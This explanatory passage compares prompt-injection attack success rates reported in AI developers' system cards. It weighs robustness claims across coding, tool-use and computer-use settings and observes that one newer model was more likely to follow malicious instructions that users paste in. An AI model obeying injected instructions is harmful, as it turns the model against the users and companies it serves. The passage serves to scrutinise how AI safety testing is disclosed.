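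In September, Anthropic wrote that all Claude models were "substantially more robust" than other frontier models. The attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 6.5% for Fable 5, compared with 9.2% for the closest competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The gap between Fable 5 and Gemini is equivalent to one scenario out of 37, which is too small to support the claim. Qwen 3.8's overall score isn't comparable because it leaves out the computer-use scenarios, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often (4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use).

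#### What developers disclose

These scores for OpenAI, Google and Meta models come from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic reports much more detail about its own models, including results for each setting, with and without safeguards. In February 2026, VentureBeat described it as the only AI developer publishing such numbers. In the results published then, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a limited coding environment. In computer use with thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

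Most of the criticisms above rely on details that Anthropic itself published, including the thinking error, the effects of rerouting and the 90.93% figure. A developer that publishes only one reassuring percentage gives critics much less to examine, so finding more problems in a detailed system card isn't evidence that the model is less safe.

Even a detailed card covers only the attack routes its developer chose to test. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its card, but warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the exception is text that users paste into the conversation themselves. In the summary at the top of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes the model only as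 more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The exception could matter more than the improvement to a company whose staff often paste in emails from strangers.
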